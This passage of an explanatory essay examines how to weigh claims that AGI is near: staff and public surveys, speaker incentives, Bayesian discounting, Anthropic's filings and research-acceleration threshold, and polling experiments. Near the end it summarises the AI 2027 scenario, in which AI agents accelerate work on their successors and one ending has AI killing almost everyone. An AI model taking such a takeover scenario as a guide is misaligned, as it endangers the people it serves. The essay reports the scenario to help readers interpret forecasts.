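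Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, which converted them into a growth rate for the US economy in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. No respondent forecast these rates directly.

Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. If the "don't know" rate for the Nobel question was in that range, the 39% reported as expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were only about 31% to 34% of all the adults who were asked. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the median growth rate implied by their answers was almost the same, at 5.6%. The largest change was on the Nobel question, where the share rose from 39% to 44%.

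The survey is much better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than anything in the Axios stories, because it gives readers a figure they can weigh, "ninety-one per cent of the 1,334 who answered", instead of "some employees". But the company polled its own workforce, and staff who expect less from AI may have been less inclined to respond. A Nobel-level discovery also wouldn't show that a system is AGI, since the system could make one and still be unable to run an office. The report repeatedly notes that the staff's answers are not the company's plans or official forecast, so writing "Anthropic predicts a Nobel-level AI by 2030" would repeat the error in Axios' page title.

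The survey also can't settle whether the staff are right. Treating 1,334 colleagues as independent witnesses would count the same evidence many times. Suppose each yes had a likelihood ratio of just 1.01, and each no counted equally in the other direction. At 91% to 9%, the surplus of about 1,100 yeses would raise a 20% belief above 99.9%, which is more confidence about the future of science than any poll of one company's staff could justify.

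It is also unclear why the staff expect so much. They may have expected rapid progress before they were hired, or their work may have persuaded them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and producing so much that even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read it all. Anthropic could help to separate these explanations by asking new employees the same questions in their first week and again a year later. The agreement about what AI can do today is weak evidence that secret capabilities aren't the main reason for the gap, although staff may have answered with only the released models in mind.

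People can also misjudge their own experience. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked how much AI had increased the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. These can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project didn't need a dashboard. The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways and got medians from 1.4x to 2x. On one of those measures, the median estimate of the gain a year earlier was 1.3x, and the median forecast for a year later was 2.5x.

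METR suspected that even the value figures were too high. In an experiment it ran in early 2025, 16 software developers had overestimated AI's time savings by an average of 40 percentage points. In the new survey, seven people claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more measures of value. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. Answers to two questions about value should have matched but didn't. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group.

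That last result could mean that METR's staff judge themselves more accurately, or that they have absorbed their employer's scepticism, much as Anthropic's staff may have absorbed its confidence. METR lists both explanations and leans weakly towards the first. Its sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and many of the other participants were METR's own staff or their professional contacts.

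Anthropic's finding that 59% of its staff finish suitable tasks in a quarter of the time measures speed, so METR's doubts about measuring speed apply to it. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge an employee's gains less generously than the employee does.

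## Allowing for the speaker's interests

Many of the Anthropic staff who expect rapid progress will be richer if investors come to expect it too. So will most people who announce that AGI is near, since they tend to run, fund or work for AI companies. Critics regard such announcements as mostly hype, meaning claims that go beyond their evidence and raise expectations, whether or not the speaker believes them. Anyone reporting a claim about AGI has to decide how much to discount it for the speaker's interests.

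### How an undefined goal attracts money

Hanna and Bender argue that AGI is a vague promise of abundance that lets executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private and public money. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes AGI's "market-boosting function". Ever-larger models need more computing power, and investors will keep paying for it only while they expect an enormous payoff. AI Now also calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change but AGI might solve it.

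Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the fullest account of how this might work. Ordinary hype concerns a product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check it in the present. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, so no result can show that a company has failed to build it.
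2. Nobody knows what it would be used for, so its promoters can offer it as the answer to almost anything.
3. They describe it as close enough to justify spending now, but vaguely enough that they never have to answer for a missed date.
4. Investors' money pays for better models, and visible progress makes the next promise easier to believe.
5. Officials who think their country is in a race to AGI hesitate to regulate the companies running it.

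On 21 January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, appeared with President Trump and Sam Altman to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for AI. "AGI is coming very, very soon," he said, before promising superintelligence and a golden age. He didn't define AGI or give a date. That April, SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI.

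Son had an interest in being believed, because the value of SoftBank's stake depends on what later investors will pay. But he was risking his company's money, which suggests that he believed at least some of what he said. His remark is therefore weak evidence that he was lying and equally weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

The pattern predates venture capital investment in AI. On 7 July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a computer running a program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose research it funded. After about 50 attempts, the "perceptron" had learned to tell left from right. The next day's New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

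The Navy set a date for only part of that. It expected to finish a first machine, able to read and write, in about a year at a cost of $100,000. By 1960 Rosenblatt had a machine that could recognise simple shapes. He later complained about the press's excitement, but he had told the Times himself that conscious machines were possible in principle. AI Now describes a similar case from the 1980s, when the US government spent a billion dollars on a "Strategic Computing Initiative" that failed to meet its own goals. Apparently, any funder with a large budget and high hopes can fill the role that Belsunces Gonçalves gives to venture capital.

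The perceptron also shows the risk of dismissing a claim because of who made it. The Navy was promoting its own project, but neural networks, which descend from Rosenblatt's program, can now talk, see and write.

Belsunces Gonçalves asserts that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds, which would be a simple test. One forecast the paper cites fits this theory poorly. In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and a date 17 years away gives investors little reason to act quickly.

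Claims about AGI don't reliably bring in money, either. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target by $10 billion. This was eight weeks after Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI. They might have reduced them further without the talk of AGI, so this one case can't show whether such claims help raise money.

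The link to regulation is also uneven. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Critics can exaggerate too. AI Now writes that AI companies "constantly assert" that AGI is months or weeks away. It cites an essay in which Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and a Microsoft paper about "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Neither gives such a date. Later, AI Now quotes the industry's claim as "as little as two years".

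### Hype from researchers and admirers

Executives produce some of the hype about AI, but *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) traces much of it to the research community. Researchers build tests that measure less than their names suggest, then describe the results in words such as "superhuman". Funders expect quick returns, which gives researchers an incentive to exaggerate how new their work is and play down its problems. Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the figure for 2013, and many leading academics receive some of this money. A reporter who wants a disinterested view from a professor should therefore ask who funds the professor's lab.

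Thais counts as hype any claim about AI that lacks support from reproducible experiments or mathematical theory. That is a good standard for statements about what a model can do today, but not for forecasts, because no experiment can confirm a date in advance. Both "AGI is 50 years away" and "AGI is two years away" would be hype by this definition. Thais's assessment that language models were perhaps of "limited practical utility" also looks wrong now, given how much paid freelance work they can do.

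Sympathetic commentators with no stake in a company can still exaggerate its results. In spring 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public. According to one much-repeated figure, Mythos could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, against 1% for an earlier model. But the test used a mock-up of the browser without some of its main defences, and nearly all the full successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

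Critics of this coverage say people should read launch documents as advertising. Others reply that companies don't usually advertise by publishing long accounts of their product's faults, including mistakes outsiders would have struggled to discover. The reply has some force here, because the 4.4% figure came from Anthropic. Commentators who quoted only the 72% made the model sound more capable than the full results did.

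### What insiders say when it costs them something

Insiders may sincerely believe what they say. According to Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that the gap between industry and academia may exist because optimists choose to join AI companies.

Private remarks offer one way to check. Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show its founders discussing AGI in earnest years before they had a product to sell. Some of these emails went to Musk, who was funding them, so the senders had an interest in pleasing him. But in September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, risked offending Musk by telling him that the company structure under discussion could make him a dictator through control of AGI. This is good evidence that Sutskever took AGI seriously, but not evidence about when AGI will arrive.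 Anthropic's staff were similarly optimistic in an internal poll.

Other insiders have risked money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His short timelines at the time are hard to explain as loyalty to an employer. He now leads a forecasting group whose reputation depends partly on those timelines, so his interests have changed.

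Warnings from chief executives are harder to assess. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher quoted by Barfield, thinks some of them are a sales pitch in which executives present the technology as so dangerous that only their own companies can be trusted with it. He may be right about some warnings, but if both optimism and alarm are treated as marketing, nothing an executive says could count against the theory. It is more useful to ask what the speaker would lose if people acted on the warning.

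On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei later proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A slowdown could be expensive for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, against third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

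But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as ruling out most of this slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins in. Anthropic therefore loses little from the warning unless its rivals agree to slow down, in which case they would lose too. The warning is some evidence that Amodei expects powerful AI soon, but much weaker evidence than a slowdown by Anthropic alone would have been.

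Sceptics have interests as well. Hanna and Bender end their essay by recommending their book, *The AI Con*. Yann LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, and he has since left Meta to start a company based on a different approach. When he made that remark, his employer was spending heavily on language models, so it deserved more weight than the same remark would today. A successful AI company can earn far more than a book can. Reputation may matter more than money, because someone who has spent ten years telling the public that AGI is near, or that it is nonsense, will find it painful to change their position.

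### How much to discount a claim

A speaker's motive makes a statement weaker evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose a company would have a 90% chance of saying "AGI soon" if AGI were near and a 60% chance if it weren't, because the claim helps it raise money either way. A listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is true.

In 100 such situations, AGI would be near in 20, and the company would say so in 18 of them. In the other 80, AGI would not be near, but the company would still say it was in 48. The listener would therefore hear "AGI soon" 66 times, and it would be true 18 times, or 27%. Hearing the statement raises the listener's estimate by only seven points, from 20% to 27%.

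Silence would be more informative. The company would stay silent in 2 of the 20 situations where AGI is near and in 32 of the 80 where it isn't, so a listener who hears nothing should lower their estimate of the chance that AGI is near from 20% to about 6%. It is worth reporting when a company with a strong interest in promoting AGI declines to do so.

The result depends heavily on how readily the speaker would make the claim if it were false:

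| Chance of saying "AGI soon" if it is near | Chance of saying it if it is not | Belief after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |

In the first row, the speaker would make the claim whether or not AGI is near, so the listener stays at 20%. "They would say that anyway" is therefore a reason to ignore a claim, not to believe the opposite. The claim would count against AGI being near only if the company were more likely to make it when AGI is far off. That could happen if executives talked up AGI to calm investors after progress stalled, but a critic who thinks so needs evidence of the stall.

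### What a falsehood would cost

Nobody can look up the probabilities in that table. But people are less likely to say something false when it could cost them a lot, so the setting of a statement gives a rough guide to its weight. Here are four common settings, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Setting | What a falsehood could cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast remark | Some embarrassment, perhaps years later | Almost anything |
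| Launch briefing | Reporters publish the claim, and customers can test the product | Claims too vague to test, such as "the AGI era" |
| Safety report | Outside reviewers or the company's own staff may contradict it | Careful wording and redactions |
| Securities filing | Investors can sue | Sincere opinions and long lists of risks |

Falsifying a safety report has become riskier for AI developers. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Outside review has also had some effect. Anthropic let METR read the unredacted version of its August risk report, and without that access METR could not have said that the report understated Anthropic's acceleration.

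Securities filings carry the greatest risk for the company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if the document registering its shares for sale misstates an important fact or misleads by leaving one out, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The "criminal offense" warning on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) applies to anyone who claims that a regulator has approved the shares or checked the prospectus, so it isn't proof that a mistake in the filing is a crime.

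The law also makes filings cautious. Lawyers worry more about omitting a risk than about listing one that never happens, so a filing will mention many risks that the company considers unlikely. And a company may leave out "AGI soon" even if its executives believe it. Suppose a company would include the claim with probability 0.3 if AGI were near and 0.05 if it weren't. If a reader starts out 20% confident that AGI is near, finding the claim would raise that confidence to 60%, but not finding it would lower it only to 16%.

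### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's filings of autumn 2026 show why the wording matters as well as the setting. The company's safety policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as "a voluntary framework", has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

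On 2 November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 9 November, in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it removed the statement to investors about current models and said that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The claim is compatible with the safety documentation, which is about a single model, because the claim is about where the research is heading.

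The filing is a risky place to make such a claim, but the claim is an expectation, which is hard to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Zinner adds that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for those models, among other evidence, from METR's assessment, so outsiders can't check the basis for the decision.

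A good reason to count expectations is that a safety rule that required proof could come into force too late. Benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, and Anthropic admits in the filing that it has in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

Anthropic has reasons both to say it has met the threshold and to avoid saying so. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan, so investors could take meeting the threshold as good news. But meeting it also triggers demanding plans for security and for monitoring the company's own staff and AI systems. Mowshowitz thinks the original filing plays down the dangers of AI considerably and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. It is worth comparing the filing with Amodei's essays, because he was addressing investors in the filing and the public in the essays.

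A fair report would say that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects rather than what it has observed. Writing "Anthropic tells regulators that AI is now building itself" would present that expectation as an observation. The threshold isn't a definition of AGI, so the filing gives no date for AGI's arrival.

Filings can also show how much money a speaker has at stake. *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (Rao, 2026) reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, sold 830,000 shares on 27 November for about $75 million. He still held about 2 million shares, plus options on more than 11 million others. The sale is therefore poor evidence that he doubts the company's future, but his remaining stake is a good reason to mention his job when quoting him on AGI.

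### When a declaration had contractual effect

For several years, OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived, and by declaring it could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced systems. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for a licence to its technology, but the licence covered only systems that fell short of AGI.

That gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a motive to dispute it. These motives help explain why the leaked agreement tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, because a dollar figure is easier to argue over in court than "smarter than humans". A false declaration would also have risked a lawsuit from Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing power.

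In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. A fixed term later replaced the AGI trigger. Malik reports in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) that Microsoft has also given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models.

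When Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, he could therefore say so without affecting the contract. A formal declaration two years earlier would have put OpenAI's most important partnership at risk, so it would have been stronger evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed AGI had arrived, unless they were trying to escape the contract.

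## What the public believes and how far such claims move it

People who hear that AGI is near may not believe it, and those who believe it may not change their worries or their politics, though commentators often treat hearing, belief and reaction as one thing. Someone can hear "AGI by 2027" every week and think it is nonsense, or believe it and look forward to it. People can also fear AI without ever having heard a date.

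Whether people have heard the forecasts is the hardest of these to measure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that most Americans get some information about AI, with social media, traditional news and science communicators among the top sources, but this doesn't show which forecasts reach them. People can also worry about AI without knowing much about it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found that knowledge of AI and automation was limited while pessimism about jobs was widespread.

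### What people expect

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the public expected slower progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median date for AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years after the experts' and nine after the superforecasters'. The groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, by which time the public expected AI to manage three-hour tasks, only slightly shorter than the experts expected. Anthropic's comparison of its staff with US adults similarly found agreement about the present and a wide gap in expectations for 2030.

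The public's two answers don't fit a steady doubling rate. AI could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3 hours by the end of the year meant one doubling in about eight months. Getting from 3 hours to 8 takes another 1.4 doublings, which would take less than a year at that pace, but the public's answer of 2037 allows about ten years. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, though a much milder one. The two medians may come from different people, but many people probably don't extend a doubling trend when they name a year.

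*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey that shows how many people reject the idea of AGI altogether. Of a random sample of 4,046 adults invited to take part, 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. Respondents were asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans, and only those who said yes were then asked when.

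| When AI will do all jobs as well as humans | Share of Swedish respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% |
| In 6 to 10 years | 8.3% |
| In 11 to 15 years | 6.7% |
| In 16 to 20 years | 3.1% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% |
| Never | 71.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, respondents projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but only 5.4% gave that answer, and most said never. Among the 28% who expected AGI, nearly half thought it would come within ten years, and the group's median was around 2035. A headline writer could get either "Swedes expect AGI by the mid-2030s" or "Swedes say AGI will never come" from the same table, but only the second describes the majority.

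More respondents (34%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. Someone could consistently expect the first but not the second if they thought a superintelligence would still be bad at some jobs, such as nursing. But people may simply have reacted to the picture each question brought to mind. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question about jobs resembles the "every occupation" question, for which AI researchers gave a date of 2116, and that this wording may have made respondents more sceptical.

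Other surveys have found that the public expects AGI sooner than experts do. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a median forecast among Americans of only two years. In an early US pilot survey described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 44% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and 62% by 2037, which was also more optimistic than AI experts at the time. The surveys differ in country, year, definition and question format, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the conflicting results. The public did expect later arrival than experts on LEAP's software question, but that finding can't safely be generalized.

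Many US polls ask about the pace of AI instead of a date. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults polled by AP-NORC in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly. "Too fast" is a judgement about what is desirable, so it can't be converted into a timeline. A person who expects AGI in 2070, or never, can still think companies are building data centres too fast.

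### Whom people trust

Anthropic (2026) commissioned a much larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record, of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The federal government and international bodies got 20% each, and independent experts got 43%. The result is more credible because an AI company had little to gain from publishing it.

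The question was about who should make decisions, though, and people can believe a company's warnings without trusting it to make decisions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released the same month, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

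If both polls describe the same population, at least 40% of Americans distrust the industry's leaders and also share their alarm, because 74% and 66% add up to 140%. These views are compatible, since distrusting the people who build a technology is a reason to fear it. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so many people must have believed both.

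These polls didn't test whether a forecast persuades more people when it comes from an independent expert, though that is plausible.

### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts change people's minds by randomly assigning 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text dated this "transformative AI" to 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group got no timeline.

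Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also said whether they supported policies such as universal basic income, limits on automation, and money for retraining.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a notice from Menon's university, reproduces the abstract of the resulting article in the *Journal of Politics*. Shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for any of the three policies. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the control group. The forecast readers were more concerned about technological unemployment, but their policy views were no different.

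In the combined result, reading any forecast of mass job loss seems to have a small effect. When comparing dates, Menon and Zhang found no clear effect of how soon the losses were forecast to come, even though 2026 was two years away and 2060 was 36.

UC Merced's own news story, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), muddles this. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs. It later reports that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates, and that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The headline is also wrong, because finding little change in worry doesn't show that people aren't worried. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* then misreported the 2060 finding as showing that the 2060 forecast caused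 more worry than the 2026 one.

That last step is a common statistical mistake. Invented numbers show how only the 2060 group could differ significantly from the control group even if the date made no difference. Suppose each group had 610 people, and the researchers counted how many were worried:

| Group | Worried | Gap from control | Gap needed for significance | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
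| Control | 40% | – | – | – |
| 2026 | 44% | 4 points | 5.5 points | No |
| 2030 | 45% | 5 points | 5.5 points | No |
| 2060 | 46% | 6 points | 5.5 points | Yes |
| All three forecasts | 45% | 5 points | 4.5 points | Yes |

The 2060 group just passes the significance threshold and the 2026 group just misses it, but the two groups are only 2 points apart. A gap between them would also have to exceed 5 points to be significant, so chance could easily explain this one. The combined group passes with a smaller gap because it has three times as many people. A reporter needs a direct comparison of the 2060 and 2026 groups to claim that 2060 worried people more.

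By the same arithmetic, an experiment with groups of this size would miss a real 4-point rise in worry about seven times in ten. Menon and Zhang's result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the date but weak evidence against a small one. The news story calls the combined rise in worry "modest", but neither it nor the abstract gives a figure, so a careful account should report only that worry rose.

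Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date two years away. If so, the participants who read the 2026 text didn't believe its claim. But the experiment didn't measure how credible people found each forecast, and a near date might seem more believable now than it did in early 2024.

Related experiments also found little effect on policy views. In three earlier experiments by Zhang, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Information can still change how worried people are, sometimes by reassuring them. In *The End of Work Feels Near* (2022), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg gave people in the United States and Germany research findings on automation's likely effects on jobs. This reduced their concerns, although the effect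 depended on their prior beliefs.

### One short text and years of coverage

A participant in an experiment reads one text and answers questions soon afterwards, whereas the public has seen headlines for years. Whether a tiny effect adds up depends on how long it lasts. If one story raised the share of worried people by half a point, an experiment like Menon and Zhang's would almost certainly miss it. Twenty such stories would add ten points if the effect never faded. If half of it faded before the next story appeared, the total could never exceed one point. Menon and Zhang questioned people only once, so they couldn't measure fading.

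Repeated polls cover longer periods, and they do show large changes. The table combines Quinnipiac's results as given by Quinnipiac University (2026), Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026):

| US adults who say that | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
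| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| They fear AI will make their own job obsolete | 21% | 30% |
| The people leading AI don't represent their interests | 37% | 47% |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

Forecasts of AGI may not have caused these changes, because in the same 11 months people also used AI more, read about layoffs and saw data centres go up. An experiment can isolate the effect of forecasts, but it exposes people to far less than they encounter over months of ordinary life.

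September 2026 provided something close to a natural test of whether such claims move public opinion. Brockman announced the AGI era, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and Amodei called for a slowdown. At the end of the month, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That question may have missed an effect, since a person can fear for humanity's future and still find AI useful at work. Quinnipiac also found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier figure for that question to show whether the warnings raised it.

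Two comparisons over longer periods also suggest that people don't simply become more alarmed as they hear more about AGI. According to Gallup (2026), trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years before falling from 31% to 27% in 2026, and executives were talking about AGI throughout. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 nine months later, the public's average answer had risen only from 7.18 to 7.25, about a third of the experts' increase, on a scale where credit cards rank 7 and electricity 8.

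A long argument in person can have a much larger effect, at least on people who choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The audience was already far more worried than the general public, there was no comparison group, and Soares had an interest in the result because he co-wrote the book. The result can't be applied to people who only glance at a headline.

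### Officials, investors and journalists

Forecasts of AGI could matter a great deal without changing public opinion. A few hundred people write AI laws, fund the companies and decide what to publish, and persuading them might be enough. Some of them have clearly taken the forecasts seriously, including Ben Buchanan while he advised the White House and the columnists who wrote about AGI in early 2025.

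Some evidence suggests that a small circle has unusual influence over US policy. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a report from an advocacy institute, describes how Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to block state AI laws. President Trump then ordered David Sacks, an AI investor who advised the White House, and the head of its science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that Trump has resisted a slowdown despite the public's unease, for fear of losing ground to China.

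This is weak support for the claim that AGI forecasts work mainly through elites. It shows who had access to power, but not that a forecast changed what any of them did. An official who wants to beat China or please investors would favour light regulation whether AGI was due in 2028 or 2058. The evidence on investors is no better, since OpenAI had to cut its fundraising target weeks after Brockman's announcement. Better evidence would be an experiment like Menon and Zhang's with legislators' staff, or dated documents showing that an agency changed its plans because of a forecast. Ordinary voters may also matter. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races, and a candidate can respond to anger about a data centre without any view on AGI.

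### What a communicator should expect

Many readers will take a forecast of AGI to mean machines that can do every job, and will reject it for that reason. It helps to say first what the forecast covers, particularly if it leaves out physical work. Readers may also accept a forecast about jobs in general without applying it to themselves. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected fewer jobs, but only 30% feared for their own. Both views could be right if AI replaces a minority of workers, so a story shouldn't treat the gap as denial.

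The polls are just as likely to be misread. Landymore's headline describes a majority of Americans as "now terrified", but it rests on a finding that people saw at least a moderate chance of disaster. That finding measures how likely people think disaster is, not how afraid they are, and "now" implies a change that a single poll can't show.

Support for a pause also depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development, and the Future of Life Institute found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Reporters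 who give the share of people who want a pause should also list the other options in the poll.

In Menon and Zhang's experiment, participants who read that AI might take their jobs within two years asked for no more government help than those who didn't. This result doesn't support the fear that publishing an early date will cause panic. But the experiment was about jobs, so it can't rule out a stronger reaction to warnings about human survival.

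In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, which is evidence against the complaint that the public doesn't care. A forecast date can do little to persuade people who already want action. An official seeking support for retraining or regulation therefore has little reason to emphasise the earliest forecast, and may lose credibility by doing so if the year passes without AGI.

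## Summarising a range of dates without distorting it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AGI forecast of recent years, has an early date in its title. Published in April 2025, it told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people during 2027, but none of its authors had 2027 as a median date. Over the next 18 months, other writers repeatedly reduced the authors' wide range of dates to a single year. The mistakes are unusually easy to trace because the authors kept dated records of their beliefs.

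### What the authors believed in April 2025

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents improve gradually until early 2027, when they come close to automating all of its programming. They then speed up AI research, including work on their own successors, and within about a year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and the United States and China race to build more capable AI. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and switches to a safer design, and people survive, although a small elite may hold most of the power.

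Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

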